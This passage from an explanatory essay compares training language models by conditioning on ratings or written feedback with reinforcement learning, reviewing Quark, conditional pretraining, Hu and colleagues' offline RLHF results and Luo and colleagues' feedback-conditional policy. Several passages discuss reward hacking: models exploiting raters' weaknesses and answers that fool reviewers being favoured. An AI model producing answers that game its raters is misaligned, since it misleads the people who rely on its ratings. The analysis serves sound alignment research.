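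Steiner's first reason is that conditioning preserves variety. He says training on human feedback teaches a model to steer its text towards favoured outcomes, which removes variation that would affect the score. A conditioned model is still trained to reproduce the range of texts with a given rating, which is useful if someone wants to choose among several continuations, as in advanced autocomplete.

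His second reason is that users can ask for a high score that people still regularly achieve. The model then samples from ordinary good answers, which should exploit the raters' weaknesses less than the highest-scoring answers. He concedes that conditioning still exploits raters to some extent, especially at extreme scores. He also expects worse performance, because learning the whole distribution is harder. He is unsure how useful variety would be in a system that acts in the real world.

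One respondent who takes Turner's side of the argument about reward disputes both reasons. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples instead of using reinforcement learning, yet the model's answers varied so little that people had blamed reinforcement learning. The respondent therefore attributes the loss of variety to excessive fine-tuning or some technical detail. The respondent also denies that training on human feedback "tries" to get the highest possible score, because the resulting policies need not pursue reward, the algorithm may not converge, and the researchers check whether a model is merely tricking the reward model.

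Steiner withdrew his wording about the highest score, calling it sloppy. On variety, he suggested that imitating a model's own highly rated samples might amount to a step of reinforcement learning, but admitted that he had never seen anyone check a reward-conditioned model for loss of variety. Text-davinci-002 is only indirect evidence, because it was trained on samples filtered by rating, without the rating in the prompt.

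When the rating is either good or bad and depends only on the text, perfect conditioning and perfect reinforcement learning with a vanishing KL penalty preserve the same variety, so any difference must come from imperfect training. With a finer scale of ratings, Steiner's second point holds, since a user can request a moderately high score and avoid the highest-scoring responses, though this helps only if users actually make such requests.

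### Experiments with ratings in the prompt

An early experiment closely resembles Marks's quantiliser. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) sampled text from a language model, sorted it into groups by reward, and prefixed each sample with a marker for its group. They trained the model to predict the text given its marker, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original model, and repeated the process with new samples. To generate text, they prompted the model with the marker for the best group. Quark reduced toxic, negative and repetitive text more than PPO did. With markers, a user can request at most the best group in the data, whereas with a numerical score they can request a higher reward than any sample achieved.

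In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea from the start of training. They marked each segment of the training text as good or bad according to an automatic score, then asked the model for good text at run time. Depending on the task, the score measured toxicity, leaked personal information or poorly formatted code. This conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to tenfold while largely preserving the model's abilities. It balanced reducing undesirable output and preserving abilities better than filtering or reward weighting did, but the experiment did not compare it with PPO.

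Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a version closer to the original Decision Transformer. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A separate reward model scored about 100,000 responses, a third written by the fine-tuned model and the rest taken from existing datasets. The researchers rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then put each score in the prompt before its response.

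They compared this with three other uses of reward. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10:

| Method | Use of the reward score | GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned model | none | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | train only on scores above 0 | 6.05 | 52.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | weight each response by $e^{R/5}$ | 5.62 | 89 |
| Score in the prompt | request a score of 5 | 7.06 | 90 |
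| PPO | scale the weight updates | 7.02 | 730 |

The model conditioned on a score in its prompt did about as well as PPO with an eighth of the compute. The difference of 0.04 in their ratings is too small to rank them, and each did better on one of the two sets of questions. The conditioned model used less compute partly because it generated fewer responses during training. Hu and colleagues also note that their PPO system was not fully optimised. In a smaller test of 100 questions, human judges ranked the conditioned model first and PPO second.

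Reward-weighted regression performed poorly, which shows how little the equivalence guarantees in practice. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the method produces the same kind of exponentially weighted policy as penalised reinforcement learning. But if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a $\beta$ of 5 raises the average score by only 0.2. So the method was mostly copying its mixed training data, which may explain why it did worse than the model it started from. Hu and colleagues suspect that both this method and the filtering method needed more tuning.

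The requested score was also far from the moderate request that Steiner recommends. Most training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5, but Hu and colleagues found that requesting 5 worked better. The requested score affected the answers. When asked how to improve time management, the model gave a list of tips for a requested score of 5, replied with a question for 0, and wrote about a programming task for −5.

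The experiment tests neither of Steiner's claims. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the results don't measure variety. The human judges considered richness, clarity and friendliness but ignored truthfulness. In one example, GPT-4 praised the conditioned model for citing a report that 200 million text messages are sent every minute, although the question asked for step-by-step reasoning and the model gave none. A test of rater exploitation would have to compare these ratings with a more careful check of the answers.

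### Conditioning on feedback in words

Luo and colleagues replace the numerical score with written feedback. They argue that a number loses too much information. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8, though they call for different changes. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a difficult program.

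Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, has two stages. First, a model answers a set of prompts, and people or another model comment on each answer. Training puts the comment before the prompt and teaches the model to predict the answer that received it. A user can then enter the comment they would like to receive, such as that the code is correct, efficient and compact. If $x$ is the prompt, $o$ an answer and $c$ the comment, the ideal model is

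$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\propto\pi_0(o\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,o)$$

This is the same formula as for a Decision Transformer, with a comment in place of the return.

In the second stage, the model answers new prompts while conditioned on praise, receives fresh comments on its answers, and trains on them. This resembles Douglas and colleagues' retraining loop.

Answers that earn only praise may be rare in the first dataset. Luo and colleagues hope that the model will combine what it learned from mixed comments, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having been trained on such a picture. If so, the method would depend on the kind of extrapolation that often fails when an operator requests an unusually high return. A language model may do better at this because it has already learned how words such as "efficient" are used, while a network trained only on game records has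 learned nothing comparable about a return of 5,000.

In what Luo and colleagues call pilot experiments, the method matched or surpassed two strong methods that use numerical rewards: rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the best answers, and GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They describe their implementation as naive and expect better training techniques to improve it.

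They also say the method avoids the risk of reward hacking, which seems too strong. The formula favours any answer that tends to receive praise, deserved or not. Suppose 1% of answers fool the reviewer and always receive the requested comment, while 10% of the others receive it. Conditioning on that comment raises the share of misleading answers from 1% to about 9%. Written feedback might make such answers easier to notice, but the formula still favours those that fool the reviewer.

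Some related methods give a model a critique of its first answer and train it to produce the revised one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey published in September 2026, also warns that such a model may follow critiques even when they are wrong. The survey places these methods at one end of a range, where training keeps the full text of the feedback, while methods at the other end reduce it to a single number.

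Most current training of language models is closer to optimising reward than to conditioning on it. Luo and colleagues describe numerical reward as the prevailing standard for both alignment and reasoning, and present their own method as an alternative. Conditioning on a rating or comment remains mainly a research method for language models, although *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* uses a related technique in practical robotics.
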